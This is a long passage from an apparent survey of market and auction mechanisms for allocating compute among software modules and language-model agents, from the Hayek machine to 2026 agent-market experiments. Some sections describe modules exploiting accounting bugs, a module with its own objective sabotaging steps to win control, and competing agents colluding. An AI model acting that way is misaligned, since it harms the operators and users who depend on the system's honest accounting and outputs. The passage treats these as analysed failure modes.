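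*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google ran a market among its engineering teams. Google had previously charged fixed prices, although some clusters of machines were overcrowded and others had room to spare. Teams received budgets and traded long-term quotas of processor time, memory and disk space with one another and with the company. A team could bid for a bundle, such as set amounts of all three in one cluster, and list other clusters that would do equally well.

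The auction software found prices by trial and error, much as Lange's board would have, but the teams had to pay from their budgets. The company set a starting price for each resource, equal to its cost times a factor that rose with crowding, so a planner influenced the market from the start. Stokely and colleagues rejected the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism because it was too hard to compute and didn't give everyone the same price per unit. Their method handled about 100 bidders and 100 resources in a few minutes, but it searched only for prices at which demand didn't exceed supply, not for the most valuable allocation.

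Google ran six auctions over several months. Most winning bids were for space in underused clusters, and most sales were of space in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their places in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, because rebuilding their software for a different cluster would have cost them more. Each team knew much better than the company how hard its software would be to move, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. Bidders also learned quickly. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.2% and then 0.1%.

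Stokely and colleagues report large improvements in utilisation, but they didn't run a planner for comparison. A planner that charged more for crowded clusters might have led to many of the same moves. The bidders were also teams of people, who understood what their work was worth and could redesign it when prices changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about markets inside companies than about markets among programs.

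### Why these markets stayed rare

Researchers have repeatedly returned to computational markets, but few of these markets have lasted. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, trace this pattern back to the pricing schemes of the 1960s. Those schemes were complicated, and the people sharing a computer mostly cooperated under a single organisation. Clever scheduling gave them most of what they wanted without bidding.

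Overhead is a weaker objection to markets among language-model agents than it was to markets among small programs. If six agents each spend 200 tokens on a bid for a task that takes 25,000, the bidding adds about 5%. Working out what to bid can take far more tokens, as with the Claude models that used over twice as many tokens to forecast a task's token use as to do the task. An auction would still require far too much computation for choosing which experts handle each token inside a neural network.

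Early markets were also insecure. Spawn had no real protection against users who forged its currency, and a market is pointless if a program can edit its own balance or take processor time without paying. Modern operating systems can isolate programs and limit what they use, and an operator can keep the accounts on a machine that the agents can't reach. Budgets may then improve security. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* argues that a program that must pay for compute with scarce currency can do only limited damage by flooding a system with requests. The agents that submitted 2.4 million job requests in Anthropic's experiment would have run out of money. But a single weakness can still defeat the isolation, and language-model agents are much better at finding weaknesses than the programs of 1992 were.

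Shneidman and colleagues describe how play money loses its usefulness when heavy users run out, others hoard it, or new users arrive with fresh credits. They suggested using real money instead. Real money is now much easier to use because model calls already have a price in dollars, and an agent's budget can be an actual spending limit.

The strongest reason not to use a market is that the parts often share a goal. Pricing can make such a system worse. Suppose one module holds a large table of data, each lookup uses compute worth 1, and the values other modules place on lookups are spread evenly from 0 to 10. At a price of 1, the modules would buy every lookup worth more than it costs. If the table's owner maximises its own profit, it will charge 5.5, which prevents half of those lookups and loses a quarter of their net value. The other modules may also waste memory on their own copies of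 the data. A programmer who noticed this would probably merge the table with the modules that use it. Coase used similar reasoning to explain why firms exist.

This reason still applies to a team of agents that run on one model, with compatible instructions and a single operator, but not to modules from different companies or copies with conflicting instructions. Miller and Drexler made much the same distinction in 1988, when they criticised a design that assumed programs would never exploit one another. They argued that it would work only within something like a single firm.

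Each part of a system must also estimate how much compute it needs. Shneidman and colleagues observed that people find it hard to predict how much compute a job will use, and even harder to put a value on it. A bidder that asks for too little may win compute it can't use, while one that asks for too much is likely to lose to more efficient rivals. Language models have the same problem. In MarketBench, the typical token forecast was about a fifth of actual use. An agent can limit the harm from bad estimates by buying compute in small amounts as it works, as Spawn's tasks did when they paid to continue. But this works only if half-finished work is worth something or the agent can still afford the price when it is almost done.

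## Economies in which modules buy the right to act

In an internal market, modules can also buy the right to take the next step in a shared task. This gives half-finished work a price, because a module that can continue the work will pay for it. Gemp and colleagues built agents that trade in this way. The payments also serve as *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each module contributed to a result so that the system can reward or change that module.

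### A competitive chain

Suppose a task has three steps, each step uses compute that costs 1, and finishing the task earns a reward of 10. Several modules can do each step, and they bid for the right to do it. The winner pays its bid to the module that did the previous step, does its own step, and sells the right to do the next one. The module that does the last step collects the reward.

The last step is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to a module that can do it. A module that wins the step with a bid of 5 makes a profit of 4, so a rival can bid 6 and still profit. Competition pushes the bids towards 9. A module that does the second step can then sell its result for about 9, so the second step is worth 8. By the same reasoning, the first step is worth 7.

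| Step | Income | Cost of compute | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, from the buyer of step 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9, from the buyer of step 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 10, the reward | 1 | 9 |

The buyer of the first step pays 7 to the task's initial owner, such as the operator. This payment equals the reward minus the cost of all three steps, so the operator gets nearly all of the net value and the modules earn little more than their costs.

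The prices take time to form. Until some module has earned the reward, a half-finished task sells for nothing. Modules that do the last step earn the reward first and bid up the price of that step, and only then is the step before it worth paying for. The reward therefore travels back one step at a time as the system repeats the task. A module at the first step needs only the price of its own result, not information about the final reward or which modules do the later steps.

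Prices also stop the system from spending compute on a task that costs more than it earns. If compute cost 4 per step, bids would fall to 6 for the last step and 2 for the second. Nobody would buy the first step, because its result would sell for 2 and cost 4 to produce. This is the right outcome, since all three steps together would cost 12 and earn 10.

Suppose compute costs 1 per step again, and a new module can do the last two steps together for 1.5. It can pay up to 8.5 for the second step, so it outbids the modules that can pay only 8. Once rivals can match its costs, the price of the second step rises to 8.5 and that of the first to 7.5. The new module makes money only because it makes the whole chain more valuable. These results depend on competition at every step, because a lone bidder could buy its step for almost nothing.

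### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

In 1985, the computer scientist John Holland built an early economy of this kind, the *bucket brigade*, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Its modules were simple rules, each with a condition and a message to post on a shared list. A rule whose condition matched the current messages bid an amount based on its "strength", which served as its money. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the rules whose earlier messages had triggered them. Rules that were active when a reward arrived gained strength, and new rules with fresh money replaced bankrupt ones.

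This design had two serious loopholes. Many rules were active at once and usually shared any reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if it made the result worse. The system also created money whenever it added a rule, which could cause inflation. It also isn't clear that the bidding helped much. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson found that competition between bids did not improve performance in a simplified version of Holland's system.

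Jürgen Schmidhuber closed the second loophole in 1987 with a family of designs that conserved credit. Modules could pay one another and earn rewards from outside, but they could not create money. In 1989 he applied the same idea to a neural network, using connection strengths as the money. But as Kwee and colleagues acknowledge, modules in one of the 1987 designs could still steal from one another and spend the money in ways that didn't help the system.

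Eric Baum's *Hayek machine*, developed in the 1990s and named after the economist, added strict property rights. One module at a time owns the whole "world", meaning the current state of the task. Only the owner can act on it, collect a reward from it or sell it. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the full rules for a later version.

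Each module is a small program with its own money. In every auction, each module runs on a simulated copy of the world and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids this estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner of the right to act, carries out its actions, and receives any reward plus the winning bid in the next auction. An owner can keep the right by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

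A module with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy its starting capital. The copy then pays its parent a tenth of its profits. If a module's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns what is left to the parent. A new module that acts recklessly therefore loses its parent's money instead of newly created money. Modules also pay a small tax on every instruction they run, which is in effect a price for compute.

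Baum and Durdanovic took the principles of ownership, voluntary trade and conserved money partly from Miller and Drexler's agoric designs. They argue that under these principles, if modules accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system gets from the world. The modules start as random code and are far from rational, but those that make bad trades go broke. Recent economies of language-model agents, such as *Economy of Minds*, build on this work.

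### Blocks World

Baum and Durdanovic tested the Hayek machine on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template. The system has to rebuild it on a second stack by moving one block at a time among the three other stacks, and then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of a template with *n* blocks earns a reward of *n*. The system gets no reward for partial copies or for progress along the way.

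The economy learned to solve nearly all problems with 100-block templates, and its best run solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks. Hundreds of modules acted in sequence on a large problem, and each made tens of moves. A neural network trained to evaluate positions could handle only eight blocks, even on an easier version in which it didn't have to declare when it had finished. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs instead of an economy of small ones, handled four or five blocks.

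These results relied on a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the economy evolved a rough substitute and solved problems of about 50 blocks. When the researchers added an instruction that made random choices, the economy evolved the exact function, but this version ran so slowly that after a week of training the system had only reached problems of 20 blocks.

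The modules specialised without being told to. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand "stackers" tried different ways of adding correct ones, and "closers" declared the task finished. Stackers bid roughly in proportion to the number of blocks that would be correct after their moves. At the start this number was low, so a cleaner won. Once the wrong blocks were gone, the stacker that made the most progress won each auction, until no blocks were left to add and a closer took over.

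This method uses a lot of compute to choose each action, because many modules simulate their moves and only one gets to act. A planner could run the same simulations and pick the highest estimate. Producing good modules and accurate estimates is harder, and the economy did this during training by letting profitable modules multiply and removing the rest.

### What happened without the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the system with some of its rules relaxed. In one test, each module's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so the highest bidder no longer won automatically. Other researchers had recommended this rule for Holland's type of system, but under it the economy never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the hand-written counting function.

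The competitive chain shows why a lottery is so damaging. Suppose the best module bids 8 for the second step, and 100 useless newcomers each bid 0.1. The best module wins only 44% of the time, so the seller receives 3.6 on average instead of 8. The first step is then worth 2.6 instead of 7. With hundreds of steps, almost none of the reward would reach the modules that start the work.

Losing money from the economy has a similar effect. If 1% of every payment disappeared, only 13% of the reward would remain after 200 payments. The tax on compute also removes money, and when Baum and Durdanovic set it too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random modules. They had to keep it below 0.00001 per instruction. This limits how strongly such an economy can discourage waste, at least while its modules are still learning and have little income.

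When the system allowed modules to create money, sometimes because of a bug, they quickly evolved to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. Baum explains in *What Is Thought?* (quoted in Somers 2010, *Compuchemical Economies*) that real problems are very hard, so evolution will find any easier way to earn money. The accounts therefore need to be correct from the start, because selection favors modules that exploit accounting errors.

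### How far the results extend

The economy did less well on other puzzles. It learned to put about half of a Rubik's cube in order and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a traffic jam, it solved 15 of 40 commercial problems across all runs and at most nine in any single run, while genetic programming solved none.

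Baum and Durdanovic reported a set of five rules with which a later version of the Hayek machine could solve Blocks World at any size. Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing that version. Their system soon handled stacks of 30 blocks when they supplied the five rules by hand, but it typically got stuck at about five blocks when it had to find its own rules. Even with the right rules, letting modules have children slowed progress, because the children always bid slightly more than the established modules and so kept winning. The new implementation differed from the original in several ways, so these difficulties don't refute the earlier results, but they suggest that those results depended on careful tuning.

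The same researchers had more success with a small maze in which two positions looked identical but required opposite moves. They gave the economy one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 attempts the modules had learned to record which side they came from. Moves cost almost nothing, so every module's bid settled at 100, the full reward, as expected in a competitive chain. But the modules' wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. Wealth depends on a module's history as well as its usefulness, so it is a poor guide to how much the system needs that module now.

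### When truthful bidding is an equilibrium

Baum's argument for the Hayek machine was informal. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of it for a fixed set of modules. They define the value of letting module *i* act in state *s* as

Q(s, i) = r + γ × maxₖ Q(s′, k),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that results, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of letting the best module act next. In the competitive chain, with no discount and with compute subtracted from the reward, Q is 9 for the last step, 8 for the second and 7 for the first.

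If every module bids its Q, the highest bidder is by definition the one whose action is best for the whole system. The modules need a reason to bid this amount, so Chang and colleagues use a second-price auction. If a module has an accurate estimate of what winning is worth, its best bid in this auction is that amount. But what winning is worth depends on how much the next buyer will pay, so a truthful bid is best only if later bidders are truthful too. Truthful bidding is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own bid, but it may not be the best strategy if other modules bid differently.

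The result is stronger for tasks with a fixed number of steps. At the last step there is no later buyer, so truthful bidding is best regardless of what the other modules do. If the modules at the second-to-last step expect this, truthful bidding is best for them too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

#### Why every module needs a clone

A second-price auction creates an accounting problem when modules sell to one another. Suppose the last step is worth 9 to the best module and 4 to the runner-up. The best module wins and pays 4. If the seller receives the winning bid of 9, the system creates 5 credits from nothing. The winner could also bid 100 and still pay only 4. The seller would then receive 100, and modules would bid up to 99 for the step before it, even though the reward is only 10. If the seller receives only the 4 that the buyer pays, the earlier step seems to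 be worth 3 instead of 8, and the system may choose a worse route.

Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every module a clone. The two highest bids for the last step are then both 9, so the buyer pays what the seller should receive.

Clones also make it harder for the wrong module to keep winning. Suppose one module values a step at 1 and another values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither has a reason to change, because the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. In most of the experiments, a module and its clone shared the network that set their bids. A clone of the first module would also bid about 100, so the winner would lose about 99 each time until training brought the bids down. Clones with separate networks could in principle still get stuck with one bidding 100 and the rest bidding 0, so the protection comes from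 how the modules learn, not from the equilibrium theorem.

One experiment used a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. No version of the economy without clones found the best policy. Bids fell almost to zero in the versions where payments balanced. In the others, modules that moved away from the goal sometimes outbid those that moved towards it. The version that learned fastest had clones and set both the buyer's payment and the seller's income at the second-highest bid. This rule kept payments balanced even though randomness in the bids meant that clones rarely bid the same amount.

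#### Transfer to a new task

Chang and colleagues compare ordinary policy training to a command economy because a single objective, the total reward, trains every parameter. In their economy, each module learns only from its own payment, the next buyer's payment, and the immediate reward. But people still designed the auction centrally, and each module's bidding network learned by gradients.

This local learning might make a system easier to adapt, because a change in one part of the task need not disturb the modules that handle the rest. To test this, Chang and colleagues built a maze with two rooms and supplied three trained skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue one. They first rewarded only the green goal, then switched the reward to the blue one. The economy adapted much faster than a single network that chose among the same skills. More of the single network's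 weights changed during the switch, and by larger amounts.

The researchers call this comparison of weights suggestive, and the experiment had only three runs of each method. The skills were fixed and the economy learned only when to use them, so the experiment doesn't show that buying and selling can train useful specialists.

#### One owner at a time

When one module owns the whole state, only that module can act, which wastes hardware if others could be working too. A module also has to judge the value of the entire state even if it changes only a small part. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes dividing the state into goods that different modules can own. In a software project, for example, one module might own the tests and another the database.

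The auction then has to find prices for many goods at once. Nisan and Segal's results on combinations suggest that this can be intractable when a module needs several goods together. Ownership is also hard to define when modules see only part of the state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds the prices, and leave open how to fit standard learning problems into their design.

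### Hypotheses that bid what they promise

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what rational agents are and how they should reason, have used similar auctions to define rationality for an agent with limited compute. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward for one option is a very distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the reward for the other is 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, but that would take far too long. A sensible agent should learn to value such digits at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

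In their theory, the agent considers many *hypotheses*, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its own estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

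Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis promises a reward and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose the reward for an option depends on remote digits of π and averages 0.5. A hypothesis that promises 0.7 loses 0.2 on average each time it wins, until it no longer has enough wealth to bid 0.7. One that promises 0.49 gains 0.01 on average and can keep bidding.

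The auction gives every hypothesis an allowance, because those that have run out of money may have been unlucky and need another chance. Creating money ruined Baum's economy, but here the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. In the researchers' example, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(n × i²) credits in round *n*. The allowances add up to about 12.3 credits over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent can overestimate its rewards by at most 0.012 per round on average over that period.

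However, a small allowance can make exploration extremely slow. Suppose the agent has settled on a hypothesis that earns 0.5 per round, and hypothesis 10 would earn 1. Hypothesis 10 has to save more than 0.5 credits before it can win an auction, which would take about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the theorem and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds to 0.10. The designer has to decide how much testing to allow for ideas that currently look bad, much as a planner might decide how many hours to reserve for random trials.

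The main guarantee is that if the agent can quickly identify an option with a reward of at least some amount, its average reward will eventually be at least that amount. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable but have a known average, such as rewards based on the digits of π. Both guarantees apply only in the long run. The agent also considers only the reward from its current decision, not how that decision affects later ones.

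The theory also doesn't solve compute allocation. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Hypotheses in their auction pay for control of the decision but not for their running time, unlike the modules in the Hayek machine. The agent must use somewhat more compute than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second condition.

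*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a related market in mathematical statements, whose prices serve as probabilities. The market qualifies as a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. If the market kept pricing 50-50 bets on remote digits of π at 0.7, a trader could sell them, pay out 1 on half of them, and gain 0.2 per bet on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem, that a computable market of this kind always exists. The construction gives each trader a budget that limits its losses, just as wealth limits a hypothesis's bids. The traders only help to set probabilities, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' hypotheses compete to make decisions.

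### What the bidders may still be aiming at

The equilibrium theorem assumes that each module tries to maximise its profit. A module with another objective may be willing to take a loss to gain control. Suppose a module does the second step of the competitive chain badly, so that its result sells for 6 instead of 9, but doing the step this way is worth another 4 under its own objective. The step is then worth 6 − 1 + 4 = 9 to this module, so it outbids the modules that would do the step properly. In a second-price auction it pays 8 and loses 3 credits each time, which is also the amount the system loses.

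With savings of 30 credits, the module could do this ten times before going bankrupt. Bankruptcy limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and a module with a steady income from useful work could continue indefinitely. This calculation also holds only if the reward reflects all the harm, since a module may lose nothing for damage that the reward doesn't measure.

Oesterheld and colleagues' guarantees have the same gap. Their auction compares the rewards that hypotheses predict with the rewards that follow, so it can't distinguish between two hypotheses with the same predictions and rewards, even if one of them recommends options with harmful side effects. And because rewards are never below 0, a hypothesis loses at most the credit it bid on a single disastrous decision.

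The theory also predicts little about how such agents will treat one another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them playing a game repeatedly can end up close to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the result could be anything from full cooperation to almost constant betrayal. If the two agents are modules that should be competing in an auction, cooperation could mean collusion.

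## Language-model markets tested against central orchestrators

Chang and colleagues' proof that chained auctions can find the best sequence of steps relied on giving every module a clone. Gemp and colleagues argue that a real market wouldn't contain those clones. Two identical bidders push the price of a step up to its full value, so the winner makes no profit and has no incentive to take part. An agent's owner also has good reason to prevent copying. In October 2026, Gemp and colleagues therefore tested markets in which rival agents differ in cost and skill, and compared them with a single controller that ran the whole task.

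### When a step has only one bidder

The first experiment tested a market without competition. Each agent in a network could translate between one pair of languages at a known cost, and a finished translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With only one agent per language pair, the first-price market collapsed.

The competitive chain from the previous section, with three steps that each cost 1 and a reward of 10, helps explain why. Suppose only one module can do the last step. In a first-price auction, it learns to win with a bid close to zero. The module that did the second step then gets almost nothing, though it spent 1 on its own work and also paid for the first step, so it soon goes broke. After that, no module buys the result of the first step, and the last module has nothing to buy. It would do much better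 to bid slightly more than 2, which would cover the compute used in the first two steps and leave it a profit of almost 7. The agents in the experiment didn't learn this because their training rewarded only the profit from each separate transaction.

Second-price auctions have the same problem in another form. A lone bidder pays nothing because there is no second bid. The seller then gets nothing unless the operator makes up the difference, which came to $0.88 at one point in the translation network. Bankruptcies can spread the problem, since each one may leave an earlier step with only one buyer.

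When Gemp and colleagues put two agents with slightly different costs on each language pair, the first-price market recovered under two of the four bidding methods they tried. With four agents per pair, it worked under all four. In one of the methods that failed with two agents, each agent bids randomly around its estimate of the bid needed to win. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the agent loses half of its auctions, often to a worse rival, which can easily break a chain with so few agents.

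A market constrains how a system can be divided into specialists, because a step that only one agent can do has only one bidder. A team with one database agent and one testing agent has this problem at two of its steps. A central planner would assign those steps to the two agents directly.

### A market for research questions

The main test was the News Market, a set of research questions about invented corporate scandals. Because the scandals were fictional, a model couldn't answer from memory. It had to connect facts across four collections of documents, for example going from a company's name in an encyclopedia entry to a study number in a news story and then to a figure in a journal. Two agents could search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a "sales agent" wrote the final answer. The controller was a single model that could search all four collections,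 with the same limit of eight steps.

Gemp and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten paragraphs, only two of which are relevant. In the market, ten agents each saw one paragraph, while the controller saw all the titles and could open any paragraph.

| Method | News Market: success | Cost per task (cents) | HotpotQA: success | Cost per task (cents) |
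|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Market, best bidding method | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Controller, stronger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On the News Market, the best market solved 25 percentage points more of the tasks than a controller on the same small model, and came within about five points of a much stronger model at a tenth of its cost. This is the best result so far for a market of language models. However, the market cost three times as much as the small controller, so a fairer test would have allowed the controller three runs. On HotpotQA, the market cost eight times as much as the small controller and was no more accurate.

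A central component, the *assessor*, accounted for over 90% of the market's spending on HotpotQA and nearly half on the News Market. This separate language model rated every agent's usefulness from 0 to 10 before each auction. Without it, the agents cost less than half as much as the small controller on HotpotQA, but that comparison is misleading because the assessor did much of the routing. The bidding networks received the rating and whether the agent already owned the task, but not the task itself, and the design forced an agent's estimate of value to rise with its rating.

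On the News Market, the assessor's instructions also contained the order of the steps. The assessor was instructed to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts had been gathered, and 8 to 10 after that. The agents still had to learn what each rating was worth, but a planner that simply ran the highest-rated agent might have done about as well. The market most needs to be compared with such a planner. The controller had no assessor and no training on the task, whereas the market's scores come from the last 100 episodes of a training run.

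*Markets, not planners*, an August 2026 paper by Liu, Li and others, also combines a market with a central estimate. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, agents compete for contracts and can subcontract parts of the work. One model estimates what the work is worth, and the agents estimate only their own costs.

#### A bidding method that failed

The market that used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did worse than the small controller on both tasks. PPO compares an agent's latest profit with its recent average. As rivals learn to bid more, profit margins shrink and even a winning bid earns less than the average, so PPO lowers the agent's bids when it should raise them. The better method, Mirror Descent, learns separately what a step is worth and how far below that to bid. It lowers the bid a little after each win and raises it after each loss. Both markets used the same agents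 and auction rules, so the choice of learning method accounts for the 33-point difference between them on the News Market. An operator would have to choose the right method for every new market.

#### Deciding when to stop

The third test used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, to see whether an auction could set the right amount of effort for each problem. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and a "submitter" bid to hand in the current answer. Work stopped if the submitter won, so the system revised the answer again only when another agent bid more to continue than the submitter bid to finish.

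The auction solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. A language model that read the checker's feedback and chose between revising and finishing solved 72.6% with 0.24 revisions. Revising every answer twice gave 71.8%. Even with PPO bidding, the auction's lead over each alternative was statistically significant. But Gemp and colleagues trained the auction's value estimates and gave the central model only written instructions. Counting revisions also leaves out the compute used by the assessor, which this auction relied on too. The result is a modest success for learning when to stop, which a planner could also learn to do.

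### How much first-price bidding can lose

Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions because they need no subsidy and pass the full winning bid to the seller. But agents in these auctions bid less than a step is worth to them, some by a wider margin than others. Suppose answering a question is worth 10 to one agent and 7 to another. If the first expects weak competition and bids 6, while the second bids 6.5, the second wins and the system loses 3 in value.

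In a companion paper, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) worked out how large this loss can be. The *price of anarchy* is the total value produced when every agent bids strategically, as a fraction of the best possible total. Earlier work had shown that for a single first-price auction this fraction is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%), and at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) if the bidders' values are independent.

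The guarantee improves when the best agent has a close rival. Suppose a second bidder always values the question at no less than a fraction α of the average top value. Competition between the two keeps the winning bid, and so the value produced, at or above that floor. The general result then guarantees 63% of whatever lies above the floor, so the total is at least

α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/e) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e.

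If α is 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%, but it weakens quickly when rivals are unreliable. If two models reach 90% of the average top value, but only nine times out of ten, the guarantee falls back to 63%. With four such models it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

In simulations, the losses were far smaller. Trivedi and colleagues used recorded results from 110 models on more than 30,000 prompts and had the models bid for each prompt in an auction. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value. Always using the best single model achieved 78.1%, and a router that sorted the prompts into 20 groups and sent each group to its best model achieved 89.4%.

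The comparison with central routing favored the market because the bidders had better information than the router. Each bidder was given its own expected score on each prompt, calculated from its results on the 16 most similar prompts, and the simulation treated that estimate as the truth. A planner with the same estimates would have chosen the best model every time and scored 100%. *MarketBench* showed that real models may predict their own success much less accurately.

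The simulations also confirm that competition reduces the loss from strategic bidding. In a group of one strong general model and three weak specialists, strategic bidding lost 5.1% of the value in an unfavorable case. Replacing one specialist with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

An operator can supply the missing rival by entering its own model that always bids what the question is worth to it. If that model is worth 80% as much as the best one on average, the guarantee rises to about 93%. This should also help against the single-bidder collapse, provided the operator has a model that can do the step. But the proofs cover only single auctions. In a chain of auctions, a low bid also underpays the bidder that did the previous step, so losses may accumulate that these bounds don't cover.

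### Selection without much bidding

*Economy of Minds*, from June 2026, tests a market that depends much less on the agents' judgement of what a step is worth. All the agents run on the same language model and differ only in their prompts. One part of each prompt determines when the agent is eligible to act, and another contains its instructions. When an agent first becomes eligible, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees every newcomer one trial. The bid never changes after that.

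After that, the system selects agents mainly by removing those that go bankrupt, as in the Hayek machine. Modified copies of profitable agents enter with slightly higher bids and tend to take over the originals' turns. Every agent also pays rent, so idle ones disappear. The researchers tried letting the language model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked better. Once training ends, no more money changes hands, and the auction becomes a priority list in which the eligible agent with the highest fixed bid acts.

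The researchers deliberately limited the agents at the start. On mathematics problems, for instance, each could write only short outputs, and on financial research each had one of four tools. They tested the economy on five tasks:

| Task | Economy | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | Mean 43.9%, best run 57.0% | One unrestricted agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research | Mean 52.5%, best run 65.0% | One agent with all the tools: 45.0% |
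| Open-ended science questions | Mean 8.5%, best run 20.0% | Self-improving agents: mean 1.8%, best run 5.0% |
| Chip mappings (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | One agent: 43.1 |
| Cloud data transfer (cost, lower is better) | Mean 673, best run 657 | Evolutionary coding agent: 930 |

The paper's headline result on MATH, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, uses the best run. That run beat the unrestricted agent's 51.9%, a score the researchers took from published results, but the mean was 43.9%. The best run also looks unusually lucky, because when the researchers made the rent ten times higher, the best score fell to 47.0% while the mean fell only to 41.8%. The economy did turn very limited agents into a much better team, but someone free to lift the limits would usually have done better with one unrestricted agent.

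On the financial questions, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. The mean score fell by 4.5 points when they removed the auction, by 19 when they stopped copying successful agents, and by 26.5 when they stopped replacing failed agents with revised versions. The test had only 20 questions, so 4.5 points is less than one question and could easily be chance. The larger drops are harder to attribute to chance, and they suggest that selection contributed much more to the score than bidding. A central planner could also select agents this way, by keeping score, copying the good ones and rewriting the bad ones.

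An agent with every tool did not take over the economy when the researchers added one. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. This is encouraging for specialisation, but none of the five comparisons includes a central orchestrator that assigns steps to the same specialists, so the paper offers little evidence on how markets compare with central planning.

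### Learning when to bid

Some of the same researchers later found that bidding helped much more when the agents could learn to bid. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. One gathered wood, one mined and one crafted. Their bids decided which agent acted next and how the reward was split. An agent that won with a bid of 0.8 kept 20% of the reward that followed as its own training signal and passed 80% back to the agent that had acted before it.

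The trained team earned an average reward of 41.5 in new game worlds. When Xu and colleagues kept the agents' trained skills but replaced the bidding, the team earned 23.8 by taking turns and 25.4 with the best of three alternatives. This comparison favours bidding, since the agents had learned their skills alongside it. In a second test that avoids this problem, a team trained with turn-taking from the start reached about 15, compared with about 42 for bidding with the same training compute. Dividing the credit by random numbers, while bids still decided who acted, lowered the reward to about 31.

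The agents learned to bid through a process closer to planning than to trade. The training program returned to a saved moment in the game, lowered the winner's bid so that the runner-up acted, and played the game to the end. It then trained the winning agent towards whichever bid had led to the higher total reward for the team. The agents therefore learned to bid for the team's benefit, not their own profit. Xu and colleagues did not compare bidding with a language-model orchestrator, but their method shows how a designer can use central experiments to train a decentralised system.

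### Second attempts

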